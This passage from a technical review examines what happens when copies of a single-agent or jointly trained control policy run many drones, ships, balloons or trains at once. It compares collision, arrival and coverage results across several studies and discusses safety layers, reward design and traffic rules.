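The study's other measure, race completion, is the average share of the 21 gates that a drone passes before it crashes. League-play averaged about 90% with four copies, the group size used in training, and 56% with eight. Because these figures are averages, they don't show how many drones finished. At 56%, all eight could have crashed just past the halfway point, or half could have finished while most of the others crashed early.

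| Regime | Average lap in mixed races | Result when copies race each other |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | 4.93 s | 85% chance of a first-gate collision with four drones |
| Independent PPO | 5.02 s | About 60% of the race completed |
| Fictitious self-play | 5.06 s | About 90% completed with four drones |
| League-play | 4.96 s | About 90% completed with four drones, 56% with eight |

Fictitious self-play did as well as league-play with four copies, the group size used in training, so practice against past versions of the same policy was enough at that size. League-play did better in larger groups, which Geles and colleagues attribute to its varied pool of opponents, especially the risky single-agent ones. But even league-play became much less reliable when the group doubled.

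### What the extra speed is worth

The lap times in the table come from a separate test of 64,000 simulated races, in which the four drones could run policies from different regimes. Geles and colleagues drew 1,000 line-ups at random and ran each from 64 sets of starting positions. The single-agent policies were 0.03 seconds per lap faster than the league-play policies, or 0.09 seconds over three laps, which is a lead of about 1.4 metres at the finish. Only drones that complete a lap have a lap time, so the single-agent average leaves out the many that crashed at the first gate.

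Single-agent policies took the most first places, even though they failed to complete most of their races. League-play had the highest completion rate and rarely came last. It may have had an advantage, since its training pool contained four single-agent policies and the test also used four. The paper does not say whether they were the same four.

Which regime is better depends on the scoring rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast policy wins 40% of its races and crashes in the rest, while a careful one wins 30%, comes second in 50% and crashes in 20%. If only first place pays, the fast policy is better. If second place pays a share $s$ of the first prize, the careful policy earns more when

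$$0.3 + 0.5s > 0.4, \quad \text{that is, when } s > 0.2$$

The cost of broken drones can also determine which policy is better. If second place pays nothing and each crash costs a quarter of the first prize, the two policies do equally well. If crashes cost more than that, the careful policy is better. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that single-agent policies may be the better choice when only winning counts.

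That argument applies to a competitor with one drone in the race. An operator who runs the same policy on every drone gains nothing from first places, because one copy can win only if the others lose. A delivery fleet should be judged by how many drones arrive, so saving a few hundredths of a second cannot make up for the single-agent crash rate.

Designers can also adjust the balance between speed and safety within league-play. Raising the coefficient that scales the proximity penalty made the drones safer but slower, and lowering it had the opposite effect. Geles and colleagues chose a value at which four copies completed over 89% of the race.

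A similar trade-off exists even for a drone flying alone. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system with which Delft University of Technology won a major autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The team trained several controllers for the same track, and the more aggressive ones flew faster but less reliably. The most reliable controller succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights, but its best time was about 23 seconds, compared with about 16 for the fastest controller.

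But training with opponents does not always make a drone slower or less likely to win. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two drones together and rewarded them mainly for passing gates and completing laps ahead of the opponent. In simulated duels on tracks without obstacles, the resulting policy beat a policy that was trained alone and rewarded for fast progress, winning all 50 races on one track and 42 of 50 on another. Because the two policies had different rewards, the wins don't isolate the effect of training together. In the Zurich study, every regime relied mostly on the progress reward, which may explain why the drone trained without opponents was the fastest.

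### Policies that avoid only their training partners

Independent PPO failed for a different reason. The four drones from the same training run avoided each other almost perfectly because each network had learned its own racing line. But when Geles and colleagues raced each network against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race.

Suppose one network learns to pass high through a gate while its partner learns to pass low. Neither has to give way, so neither gets much practice at it. Two copies of the first network then both go high and collide. Training had broken the symmetry by giving the networks different habits, and copying one network removes that difference. The habits could not simply depend on starting position, because training assigned the drones to starting positions at random.

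An operator could keep the benefit by deploying all four networks together, one per drone. But a fifth drone would have to duplicate one of them, and a damaged drone's replacement would have to run the same network. Testers could also easily miss the problem, because the original four networks would have almost no collisions when tested together.

Pasumarti and colleagues saw a related failure on real drones. They trained two separate policies together, kept the one with the higher reward and raced it against policies it had not trained with. One opponent had transferred badly from simulation to the real drone and flew in unfamiliar ways. In three races against it, the jointly trained policy crashed every time, twice while clearly in the lead. They conclude that it is hard to predict how such a policy will perform against a new opponent. Their results tables omit races between a policy and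 itself, so they do not show how well copies of the policy they kept would avoid each other.

### Missing information or missing practice

Unlike the policies trained with league-play, the single-agent policies could not observe other drones and never trained with any. The 85% collision rate alone cannot show which difference mattered more.

Adding opponent inputs to the solo training would not teach the network to respond to opponents, because those inputs would carry no information with no opponents on the track.

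The independent PPO results show that observing opponents and training with them is not enough for copies to avoid each other. These policies did both, but their training partners had become predictable. Policies trained with fictitious self-play had the same kind of observations and did much better among copies, so the choice of training opponents matters.

A fifth regime tested whether it matters how the network processes its observations. In the other multi-agent regimes, an attention-based encoder turns the list of opponents into a fixed-length summary, whatever their number or order. Geles and colleagues removed this encoder from league-play and gave the network a plain list with room for ten opponents, filling empty places with zeros. The resulting policy performed worse than the single-agent baseline and crashed into gates more often than into other drones. It had the same information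 about opponents and the same kind of training as league-play with the encoder, but the unstructured input interfered with flying itself. The result supports using the encoder, but it is weak evidence of how well a policy could avoid other drones without one.

The missing comparison is a policy that trains among solid opponents but can't observe them. It might still avoid some collisions, because its copies could use their own positions to aim for different sides of the gate, like hospital robots that know which end of the corridor they are at. Solo training gives a policy no reason to do this, because the fastest line is best from every starting place when no other drones are there. If the blind policy got through the first gate safely, much of the 85% would be due to the lack of joint training rather than to blindness. The policy would probably still work less well later in the race, when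 a drone's own position no longer indicates where the others are.

### Evidence from real drones

Geles and colleagues raced the single-agent copies only in simulation and used the league-play policy for real flights. Copies of that policy flew three races each in groups of two, three and four. Every drone finished in the groups of two and three. In the groups of four, the drones passed 229 of a possible 252 gates, or 90.87%. One drone can miss at most 21 gates, so the 23 missed gates mean that at least two of the twelve starters crashed. A motion-capture system with 42 cameras gave each drone the position and velocity of every competitor, and a fleet outside the laboratory would not have such a system.

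Copies of a single-agent policy might collide less often on real drones than in simulation. In the real races, each autonomous drone waited a random 50 to 250 milliseconds after the start signal, to match human reaction times. Two such delays differ by 67 milliseconds on average, which puts two drones about a metre apart at average racing speed. That gap might let some copies pass through the same gate one after the other.

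In earlier work from the same Zurich laboratory, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a drone called Swift without opponents, then raced it against three human champions in real races. Swift won 15 of 25 races, and four of its ten losses came from colliding with the opponent. Its collision rate was much lower than that of the copies in simulation, but the conditions were easier. Swift faced only one opponent at a time, who could see it and react to it, and it tended to take off first and pull ahead.

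At the April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi, more systems built for solo flight raced together. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes two races with four drones each, none with a dedicated collision-avoidance system. Two drones finished the first race and two crashed; none finished the second. The Delft drone had flown the two laps alone in 16.56 seconds but came third in the multi-drone event, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute this result to its lack of collision avoidance. Azhari's team came second in 37.2 seconds.

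Each team had built its own system, so the drones were not running copies of one policy. This may have helped, because Azhari and colleagues counted on differences in speed to keep the drones apart. Copies on identical drones fly at nearly the same speed and would stay close together for longer.

Drones can also disturb each other without touching. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes another autonomous race between four drones, held in January 2026. Two drones clipped gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and only one finished. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher with one of the competing teams, said that disturbances from a nearby drone can affect a drone's sensors and make it lose control.

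Geles and colleagues added downwash, the air that propellers push downwards, to their multi-agent simulator. They tested its effect with two drones flying in circles, one half a metre above the other. When the lower drone's policy had been trained without downwash, the drone's altitude became less steady as it followed the upper one. With a policy trained with downwash, the lower drone sped up and overtook, which kept it out of the disturbed air. A policy trained alone never encounters this disturbance, so its copies might still fly through each other's wake even if an added rule stops them from touching.

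## Ships in the Singapore Strait: policies trained on recorded traffic

Unlike the solo drones, which trained on an empty track, a ship policy can learn from recordings of real traffic, in which every captain was already avoiding the other ships. In *JAXNAVISIM* (2026), Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues at Singapore Management University trained policies for the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest waterways. They tested the policies first on one ship among recorded traffic, then with copies steering many ships at once.

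### From recorded tracks to a policy

Large ships broadcast their position, speed and heading by radio. The simulator, JaxNaviSim, uses about 141 million of these reports from 2024, covering eight regions of the strait. Four are anchorages, where ships move slowly between anchored ships. The other four carry through traffic: two stretches of one-way lanes, called TSS East and TSS West after the strait's traffic separation scheme, and two intersections where ships join, leave or cross the lanes. Each region has its own policies, trained on traffic from January to September and tested on traffic from October to December.

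Every recorded passage by a large cargo ship or tanker becomes a task. The controlled ship starts where the real one did and has to reach the place where the real one anchored or left the region. Every ten seconds it takes an action $(\Delta x, \Delta y, \Delta\psi)$, the change in its position and heading. Two successive points of a recorded track give the action that the real ship took, so the recording contains an answer for every step, and imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce it. Pham, Brahmanage and Kumar (2025), in *ShipNaviSim*, an earlier simulator of the strait, did this by minimizing

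$$\sum_{(o,a)} \lVert \pi(o) - a \rVert^2$$

over all recorded pairs of observation and action. The main imitation policy in JaxNaviSim, FM-BC, uses a more flexible method called flow matching, which turns random noise into a plan of four actions, or 40 seconds of sailing. It observes its own ship, its goal and the ten nearest vessels within one nautical mile.

FM-BC is a single-agent policy because each training example has only one controlled ship. But when two tankers met in the strait, both tracks went into the training data, each with the other ship as a neighbour. The policy can therefore learn how ships share the water, such as by keeping to a lane.

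### Replayed ships never react

In the one-ship test, all other vessels repeat their recorded movements whatever the controlled ship does. In the notation used for shared policies, the test measures $\hat V(\pi, d)$, where the default behaviour $d$ is to repeat the recording.

Suppose a tanker once slowed down to let a cargo ship cross ahead of it. In the replay, the tanker slows and speeds up again at the same times as in the recording. If the policy brings the cargo ship there two minutes late, the tanker speeds up into its path. Replay can therefore produce collisions that a real crew would have prevented. It can also make the policy look safer than it is, because a recorded ship may give way even when the policy's ship has done nothing that would lead a real crew to do so.

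Researchers on self-driving cars often choose deliberately to replay recorded traffic. *DriveMLP* (2026) rewards a car by comparing it with the recorded human driver, whose path would no longer be a sensible reference if the surrounding traffic reacted. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) treats reactive traffic as essential for training but tests among replayed cars, so that errors in the traffic model cannot affect the tested car's score. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), replayed traffic produced many collisions once the tested car departed from the recording, and learned traffic models that could react produced far fewer. *nuPlan-R* (2025) surrounds the tested car with learned reactive drivers. Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* that researchers usually test single-ship methods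 among vessels that sail straight ahead or follow recordings.

### Contact and arrival

Pham and colleagues treat each hull as a rectangle with rounded ends. For a ship of length $L$ and width $B$, this is every point within $B/2$ of a centre line $S$ of length $L - B$. The clearance between ships $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij} = \text{dist}(S_i, S_j) - \frac{B_i + B_j}{2}$$

and they collide if $d_{ij} \le 0$ at any of the simulator's ten-second steps. The collision rate is the share of controlled-ship passages with at least one such overlap. Some brief contacts escape the count, since a ship at 10 knots moves about 50 metres between steps.

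*ShipNaviSim* had used a cruder measure, the share of time steps in which another ship was within 555 metres. That measure would be useless in an anchorage, where the recorded ships themselves came within 250 metres of another vessel, measured centre to centre, in 77–86% of test passages.

A ship reaches its goal if it comes within 100 metres of the recorded end point no more than 100 seconds after the recording ends. In the through-traffic regions, the radius is 200 metres and the ship has up to 1,000 steps. The ship does not have to stop at the end point, and a contact does not end the episode, so a ship can pass through another hull and still count as an arrival.

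### One ship in the anchorages

With one controlled ship, FM-BC reached its goal in 78–93% of anchorage passages and collided in 20–45%. The most crowded anchorage had both the highest arrival rate, 93.1%, and the highest collision rate, 45.1%. Because these rates add up to 138%, the ship must have hit another vessel and then arrived on time in at least 38% of passages there. The recorded ships had no collisions in the same passages.

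Most of these collisions happen because the policy passes too close to other vessels, not because the replayed vessels can't react. In one anchorage, Pham and colleagues counted each vessel once for every passage in which the controlled ship hit it. Of the 2,069 cases, 1,837 involved a vessel at anchor, which could hardly have dodged in reality either. In the most crowded anchorage, the recorded ships' closest approach was typically 76 metres from hull to hull, compared with 8.5 metres for FM-BC.

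The benchmark's tracking error hides this. It compares the simulated position $\hat p_t$ with the recorded one $p_t$ over $n$ steps:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert^2}}{n} = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square distance between the two. FM-BC's average error in one anchorage was 23 metres, which sounds like less than a ship's width. But a typical passage there has about 76 steps, and for a passage of that length an error of 23 metres means an RMSE of about 200 metres. Some of that distance comes from running early or late on the right path, which is harmless among anchored ships but not among moving ones.

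A low tracking error did not guarantee arrival either. GLRP forecasts a ship's whole track at the start and then follows the forecast blindly. Its error in that anchorage was 17 metres, lower than FM-BC's, but it reached the goal in only 53% of passages and collided in 24%.

Two methods train FM-BC further with reinforcement learning, one on recordings and one in the simulator. They raised the arrival rate by 1.7 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the anchorage, but collision rates stayed within 1.4 points of FM-BC's. A third method draws 16 plans from FM-BC and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. In one anchorage, ships using this method reached 96.7% of goals but collided in 20.5% of passages.

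The reward may explain part of this. Before scaling, a ship gains 200 points for arriving, and loses 50 for leaving the region and 20 for each step in contact with another hull. It therefore loses little by cutting briefly through an anchored tanker if that lets it arrive. Methods that learn only from recordings have a further disadvantage. If the recorded ships kept clear of each other in the training months, as they did in the test months, the training data contains no examples of the collision penalty.

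### A copy on every ship

In the second test, Pham and colleagues used the four through-traffic regions and controlled every qualifying ship with a copy of the same policy. Copies of FM-BC collided in 10–14% of passages. Ships in these regions have far more room than ships in the anchorages, where the rate was 20–45%, so comparing the two rates doesn't show whether copying makes ships safer.

The fair comparison is a one-ship test in the same four regions, reported in the paper's appendix. The table gives collision rates for FM-BC and for two policies trained with PPO, the algorithm also used to train the racing drones. HR-PPO includes a penalty for departing from FM-BC's behaviour, while Independent PPO does not. Despite its name, Independent PPO runs the same network on every ship, whereas the drone study used four separate networks.

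| Region | FM-BC, one ship | FM-BC, copies | HR-PPO, one ship | HR-PPO, copies | Independent PPO, one ship | Independent PPO, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection 1 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 10.4% | 13.8% | 65.4% |
| Intersection 2 | 5.4% | 10.5% | 5.9% | 8.6% | 28.0% | 57.5% |
| TSS East | 10.4% | 14.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% | 9.2% | 68.3% |
| TSS West | 7.5% | 11.5% | 3.5% | 6.6% | 4.9% | 56.2% |

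So copying did make FM-BC less safe. Its collision rate about doubled at the intersections and rose by roughly four percentage points in the lanes. Some increase was bound to happen, because a ship among copies can be hit through its neighbour's mistake as well as its own. If a lone ship strays into a collision with probability $c$, and its neighbours stray just as often and independently, its chance of a collision becomes

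$$1 - (1-c)^2$$

For FM-BC this gives 13% and 11% at the two intersections, almost exactly the measured rates, and 20% and 14% in the lanes, above the measured rates. The estimate is rough, partly because some vessels may still follow recordings. But it suggests that FM-BC's copies were affected mostly by each other's ordinary errors, with no sign of the extra harm the drones caused each other by all choosing the same line.

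The copies did encounter situations that the recordings lacked. At the first intersection, FM-BC's average peak braking per passage rose from 0.27 to 0.41 metres per second squared when its neighbours were copies, and its arrival rate fell from 99.7% to 94.6%. *ReactSim-Bench* describes the same weakness in road traffic, where models that learn by fitting recordings have trouble responding to a vehicle that behaves differently from the recorded one.

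In TSS West, a lone ship under Independent PPO reached its goal in 99.7% of passages and collided in 4.9%, better than FM-BC on both counts. With copies on all qualifying ships, the policy still reached 99.5% of goals but collided in 56.2% of passages, whereas the formula above gives about 10%. At least 55% of passages must have included both an arrival and a collision. Someone comparing the policies by the one-ship test, or by arrivals alone, would have chosen Independent PPO, even though it collided five times as often as FM-BC when each policy ran among its own copies.

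Even when sailing alone, the ship controlled by independent PPO moved in ways no tanker could. At some point in a typical passage, it gained about 15 metres per second in a single ten-second step. In TSS West, the angle between its heading and its direction of travel peaked at more than 170 degrees, which means it was moving almost stern first. The simulator permits this because an action sets position and heading separately, within loose limits.

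Collisions probably jumped because the lone ship could weave at speed through traffic that kept to its lanes, but no such orderly traffic remained once all the large ships abandoned the recorded habits. HR-PPO's results fit this explanation. Its penalty keeps it near FM-BC, and so near the conventions in the data, and its collision rate rose by only about three points in each region. Its low collision rates in TSS West don't count as a success, though, because it reached only about 43% of goals there. Pham and colleagues do not trace the collisions to a cause or state whether independent PPO trained with one controlled ship or many, so we cannot tell from the result what training among copies would have changed.

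### Predictive Action Refinement

Since training did not reduce collisions, Pham and colleagues added a safety layer called Predictive Action Refinement, or PAR. It leaves the policy's network unchanged and works on its output:

1. The policy proposes its next four actions.
2. PAR estimates the velocity of each observed neighbour from its last two positions and extends it in a straight line for 160 seconds.
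3. It draws up 14 alternatives to the proposal: four slowdowns, six turns of up to 24 degrees and four plans that head for the goal.
4. It projects its own ship forward under each plan and rejects any plan in which the hulls would overlap.
5. If the policy's proposal passes, PAR normally keeps it. Otherwise it takes the passing alternative that makes the most progress towards the goal. If nothing passes, it takes the plan with the largest predicted clearance, which may still end in a collision.

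PAR repeats the check every ten seconds. In one test passage, it predicted that the policy's plan would overlap a 228-metre anchored vessel by 4.5 metres and substituted a turn with 7.3 metres of clearance. Without PAR, the same policy hit that vessel 100 seconds later.

With one controlled ship in the anchorages, PAR, a safety layer, cut FM-BC's collision rate from 20–45% to 1.1–3.4%. The arrival rate fell by half a percentage point in one anchorage and rose in the other three. The researchers had chosen PAR's settings on test data, but the gain held when they used October traffic to choose the version of the policy and tested it only on traffic from November and December. PAR removed 91–94% of collisions, while two other safety layers with the same forecast and hull check removed 68–89% and 50–72%.

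A version of PAR without limits on how sharply a ship may turn or change speed did even better, with collision rates below 1%. Pham and colleagues preferred the version with limits because they doubted that large ships could perform the other version's maneuvers.

PAR depends heavily on clean position data. It extends the difference between two positions, $p_t$ and $p_{t-1}$, over 16 further steps, so the forecast for the end of the horizon is

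$$p_t + 16\,(p_t - p_{t-1}) = 17p_t - 16p_{t-1}$$

If each position has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the forecast's error is $\sigma\sqrt{17^2 + 16^2} \approx 23\sigma$. Ten metres of noise therefore becomes about 230 metres of forecast error, which makes an anchored ship appear to move. In the researchers' test, noise of this size left only about 6% of PAR's benefit. At 25 metres, PAR did harm. In one anchorage, the ship collided in 26% of passages with PAR and 19% without it.

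Constant errors would cancel out in the subtraction, and using data up to 30 seconds old reduced PAR's benefit by less than 5%. The noise test did not alter the ships' own speed reports, which might give a steadier forecast than differences between positions, but the paper reports no test of this.

### Two safety layers facing each other

Pham and colleagues tested PAR only with one controlled ship and only in the anchorages. Nobody yet knows how it performs when every ship runs a copy, which is when collisions between moving vessels matter most.

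The anchorage results give some reason for doubt. PAR removed 98% of FM-BC's collisions with anchored vessels, for which a straight-line forecast is nearly perfect, and 76% of its collisions with moving vessels. The moving vessels followed recordings, so they never swerved in response to PAR.

If two ships both run PAR, each assumes that the other will hold its course, and both may turn. A neighbour sailing at 5 metres per second that makes PAR's sharpest turn will have turned 12 degrees after its four planned actions. If it then holds that heading, it will be about 150 metres to the side of its forecast position 160 seconds after the turn began. The recorded ships in the anchorages typically kept hull clearances of 76–120 metres, so an error of this size can turn a safe pass into a collision.

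The ten-second updates would correct much of this error. But two ships that keep dodging to the same side, like people meeting in a corridor, could run out of room because large ships turn slowly. PAR favors the side it chose last, which stops one ship from switching back and forth but could also keep both on a bad choice. A central planner that searches for conflict-free routes would remove the need to guess what other ships will do, but it would have to control all the ships.

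The international rules for preventing collisions at sea give each ship a role. When two powered vessels cross, the one that has the other on its right must give way with a clearly visible turn. A straight-line forecast of the other ship is correct because that ship must hold its course and speed. When two ships meet head-on, both must turn.

Krasowski and colleagues built these rules into a hand-written controller that works out a ship's role from the relative positions, headings and speeds, so two identical ships in a crossing take different roles. When every vessel ran the controller, no ships collided in their simulations, and about 97% reached their goals. The simulations were set on the open sea, without the strait's narrow lanes and crowded anchorages. Pham and colleagues have not yet added such rule-following ships to JaxNaviSim and leave this for future work.

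## When each agent can act as if alone: balloons, trains and traffic rules

Ships in the Singapore Strait sail so close together that a policy has to take neighbouring ships into account. High-altitude balloons have far more room, so copies of a policy trained alone can fly over the same region with little risk of colliding. Trains that meet on a single track cannot pass each other. In some crowded spaces, a simple traffic rule can let agents plan alone without colliding.

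### Steering a balloon by changing its altitude

A high-altitude balloon has no engine, but it can steer by climbing or sinking to a height where the wind blows in a useful direction. To stay near a fixed point on the ground, which is called station-keeping, it usually moves back and forth between opposing winds or waits in a layer with almost no wind.

In *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schuler, Kiselev and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation for a solar-heated balloon. Every minute, the policy chooses whether to climb at about 1.8 metres per second, stay level or sink at about 2.8. Its input is the balloon's altitude, the distance and direction to the station, and the forecast wind at several heights. The reward is highest within 25 kilometres of the station, lower from 25 to 50, and falls off beyond that.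 The simulator contains only one balloon, so the policy has no input about other balloons.

The task is hard even for one balloon. The real wind at a given height can blow opposite to the forecast, and climbing five kilometres to try another layer takes about 46 minutes. Schuler and colleagues therefore moved the simulated balloon with winds reconstructed from weather-balloon measurements, while the policy saw only a separate forecast.

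The trained balloon stayed within 50 kilometres of its station an average of 51% of the time in July, 39% in April, 31% in October and 20% in January. These tests left out forecasts with no opposing winds, which made up 73% of the October forecasts. Google's Loon project had earlier reached about 55% on flights lasting days or weeks.

### Several balloons over one region

Haroon and Schuler (2025) report in *Distributed Area Coverage with High Altitude Balloons Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that some researchers have run several balloons as fully independent agents, each with its own objective. Others have proposed deterministic methods for coordinating thousands of balloons around the globe. Independent balloons are close to the case where copying a single-agent policy loses nothing, because one balloon doesn't change the wind for another. If each balloon also has its own station,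 its reward doesn't depend on the others either.

The only exception is contact between balloons. Haroon and Schuler put several balloons in one simulator, but the reward has no collision penalty, an episode ends only when the time or the forecast data runs out, and their performance measures do not count contacts.

A rough calculation suggests why they could leave collisions out. Their balloons fly over a circle with a radius of 150 kilometres, at altitudes between 15 and 25 kilometres. If two balloons are at random places in this space, the chance that they are within 100 metres of each other at a given moment is about one in 170 million. Copies of one policy tend to choose the same altitude. If they always did, the chance would be about 75 times higher, but still only about one in two million.

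Copies can waste effort without colliding. If several balloons have the same station and the same winds, a shared policy will tend to send them all to the same height, and they will drift together. If each balloon can serve the ground within 50 kilometres, one balloon covers a ninth of the 150-kilometre circle. Four balloons spaced well apart could cover four ninths, but four flying together would cover only one ninth, even if each kept its station perfectly.

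Haroon and Schuler trained balloons to spread out, using a method called QMIX. Each balloon has a network that estimates the value of its three actions. During training, a further network combines these estimates into a value for the whole team, in such a way that raising one balloon's value can never lower the team's. After training, each balloon acts on its own network, although it still needs to know where its teammates are. All $N$ balloons receive the same reward:

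$$R = 10\,\frac{N_{\text{within}}}{N} + 3\min\!\left(\frac{\bar d}{d_{\text{target}}},\,1\right), \qquad d_{\text{target}} = \frac{150\text{ km}}{\sqrt N}$$

Here $N_{\text{within}}$ is the number of balloons inside the circle and $\bar d$ is the average distance between them. The second term applies only when at least two are inside.

For four balloons, the target average distance is 75 kilometres, which the team can reach even when the balloons are clustered. If they formed two touching pairs 113 kilometres apart, the average distance would be 75 kilometres and the team would receive the full reward for spreading out.

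### The geometric baseline

Haroon and Schuler compared QMIX with a geometric method that involves no learning. It divides the circle into regions, each containing the points closest to one balloon, then moves each balloon's target to the centre of its region and repeats both steps until the targets are evenly spread. Each balloon then chooses the altitude whose wind will carry it best towards its target. The method updates the targets as the balloons drift.

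In simulated 48-hour flights with teams of 4, 6 and 11 balloons, the two methods did about equally well on time inside the circle and distance between balloons, the quantities in QMIX's reward. The geometric method kept more of the circle covered over time, and its lead grew with larger teams and better winds. Haroon and Schuler attribute much of this gap to QMIX balloons flying near the edge of the circle, which the reward does not penalize. Much of the ground that a balloon covers from the edge lies outside the circle.

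The largest QMIX team also bunched together. In good winds, the average distance between its 11 balloons was 0.3 to 0.4 of the circle's diameter, compared with 0.45 for points placed at random in the circle. The reward may explain this, because the target distance for 11 balloons is only 45 kilometres, or 0.15 diameters, and spreading out further brings no extra reward.

In the geometric method, each balloon steers towards its own target as if it were alone, and the method coordinates the balloons only through the targets it assigns. The result suggests that identical single-agent controllers can cover an area well if something else gives them different goals. The method works for any number of balloons, whereas QMIX needs retraining whenever the team size changes. But Haroon and Schuler did not test copies of a station-keeping policy that all had the same station, so they did not measure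 how much clustering would reduce coverage.

### Trains that cannot back up

Flatland is a simplified railway simulator that Swiss Federal Railways developed with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The railway is a grid of cells, each holding at most one train. At every step, a train can move forward, turn at a switch or stop, but it can't reverse.

*Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020) describes a train simulator that blocks any move into an occupied cell, so every policy would have a collision rate of zero. Trains can still deadlock. If two enter a single-track section from opposite ends, neither can back out, so both stay there until the episode ends, and the trains behind them get stuck too.

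A train has to avoid a deadlock before it enters the section, because it cannot turn off after the last switch. AIcrowd's *Multiple Agents*, part of the simulator's documentation, describes a simple forecast to help with this. It assumes that every moving train will follow its shortest path and every stopped train will stay where it is. Like the straight-line forecast in the ship safety layer, it is wrong when another agent changes its plan.

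A train on its own is easy to control. In *FLATLAND*, Cantini's master's thesis at the University of Bologna, a lone train learned to reach its target in every episode. For groups, Cantini gave each train information about upcoming conflicts and let it choose only whether to go or stop. Training with this input failed for both four and ten trains, although a different format for the information gave more promising results on small maps.

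AIcrowd's *Single agent setting* reports a similar decline for a policy that treated Flatland as a single-agent problem. The policy handled one train easily, but its performance fell quickly as the number of trains grew. With two or three trains, episodes lasted more than 200 steps, which AIcrowd considers excessive for such small maps. The page does not say whether AIcrowd used the same policy for every number of trains, so the result is only loose evidence about copying.

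Mohanty and colleagues measured this more directly by running five trains on maps of 25 by 25 cells. When each train followed its shortest path, which is the best a train can do when it is alone, only 67.2% of the trains reached their targets. With a policy trained by PPO with all five trains present, 81.3% arrived. The figure was 86% for a method that also learned from a planner's solutions, and 100% for the planner itself.

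Training the agents jointly closed less than half of the gap between the solo rule and the planner. These trains could observe possible conflicts on the track ahead, but Mohanty and colleagues found that they did not coordinate their responses, and deadlocks remained frequent.

### Departure times, priorities and traffic lights

*Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes what entrants added to keep trains apart. The winning team, An_Old_Driver, used a central planner that sorted the trains by priority and routed each one around those with higher priority. The other teams trained policies and added rules.

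| Team | How it coordinated the trains | Trains that arrived | Maps attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Central planner | 98.6% | 363 |
| JBR_HSE | Messages between trains and a departure schedule | 78.5% | 336 |
| Netcetera | Central assignment of priorities | 88.1% | 229 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | Traffic lights at groups of switches | 66.4% | 230 |

The maps got larger and busier as the test went on, so a team that attempted more of them also faced harder maps. This may be why JBR_HSE had a lower arrival rate than Netcetera but a higher overall score.

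JBR_HSE trained a classifier to predict whether a train would reach its target. At the start of an episode, a train could leave only if its predicted chance was above 92%, and the threshold fell over time. Each train also drew a random number, visible to its neighbours and meant to represent its priority. Patil and colleagues later studied a similar way of breaking symmetry.

Netcetera's program built a graph of which trains were in conflict and gave priority to the train with the most conflicts, so that it would clear the way for the rest. MARMot-Lab-NUS let only one train at a time into each group of connected switches. It also made trains with the same start and destination leave one after another, since they would probably follow the same route in a line.

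All the leading learning-based entries also limited how many trains were on the map at once. This lowers the risk of deadlock, but a cautious limit delays trains that could have run safely. Similarly, Laurent and colleagues warn that if penalties for deadlock are too strict, trains may learn never to enter the map.

### Why density matters

A policy that ignores other trains can work on a quiet line and fail on a busy one without changing at all. Suppose a train needs $L$ steps to cross a single-track section, and trains from the other direction enter it at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per step. The train meets one of them if they enter less than $L$ steps apart, so the chance of a deadlock is

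$$1 - e^{-2L\lambda}$$

For a ten-step section, this is about 10% if an opposing train enters every 200 steps on average, and 63% if one enters every 20 steps.

Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, tested the effect of density with 7 to 80 trains on maps of roughly the same size. Their system, Maze-Flatland, gives each train copies of two policies. One decides when the train departs, and the other decides where it goes and when it stops once it is on the map. Castagna and colleagues trained the policies separately because a train departs only once but makes many decisions on the way, so a single policy would get little practice at departures.

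With only 7 or 10 trains, most methods performed about equally well, but a greedy agent that always tried to shorten the distance to its target got into more deadlocks. With 80 trains, Maze-Flatland kept the share of trains in deadlock at 5% or less, but only about half arrived. Most of the others never departed, because the departure policy held them back until too little time was left.

A low deadlock rate alone is therefore a poor measure of success, because trains that never depart can't deadlock. But a train that stays off the map doesn't block other trains, and Maze-Flatland still delivered more trains than the methods it was compared with.

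Castagna and colleagues also replaced each policy with a greedy version. With the learned routing policy and greedy departures, the system did as well as the full version with up to 10 trains. In heavier traffic, its deadlock rate rose to about that of the fully greedy system. The routing policy was the same at every density, so the difference was the number of other trains in the way.

For the same number of trains on the timetable, the track was more crowded when they all ran at the same speed. With 80 trains all running at full speed, about 64 were active at the same time. When some trains ran more slowly, the simulator spread the timetable over a longer period, and the peak was about 46.

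### A rule that makes planning alone safe

Traffic rules can let each agent plan alone, without training the agents together. Researchers call such a rule a social law, a restriction on actions that every agent obeys. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and Fernandez and colleagues extended it to environments with chance outcomes and numerical rewards.

To measure how well a rule works, they first compute $E_i$, the expected reward of agent $i$ when it follows its best policy in the single-agent projection. They then let every agent follow a policy that is optimal alone. The environment is $\alpha$-robust if

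$$V_i(\pi_1^*, \dots, \pi_n^*) \ge \alpha E_i \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

whichever solo-optimal policies $\pi_1^*, \dots, \pi_n^*$ the agents happen to use. Here $V_i$ is the expected reward that agent $i$ actually receives in the group. If $\alpha = 0.8$, planning alone costs no agent more than a fifth of its solo value. The definition assumes positive rewards, but a similar one works for costs.

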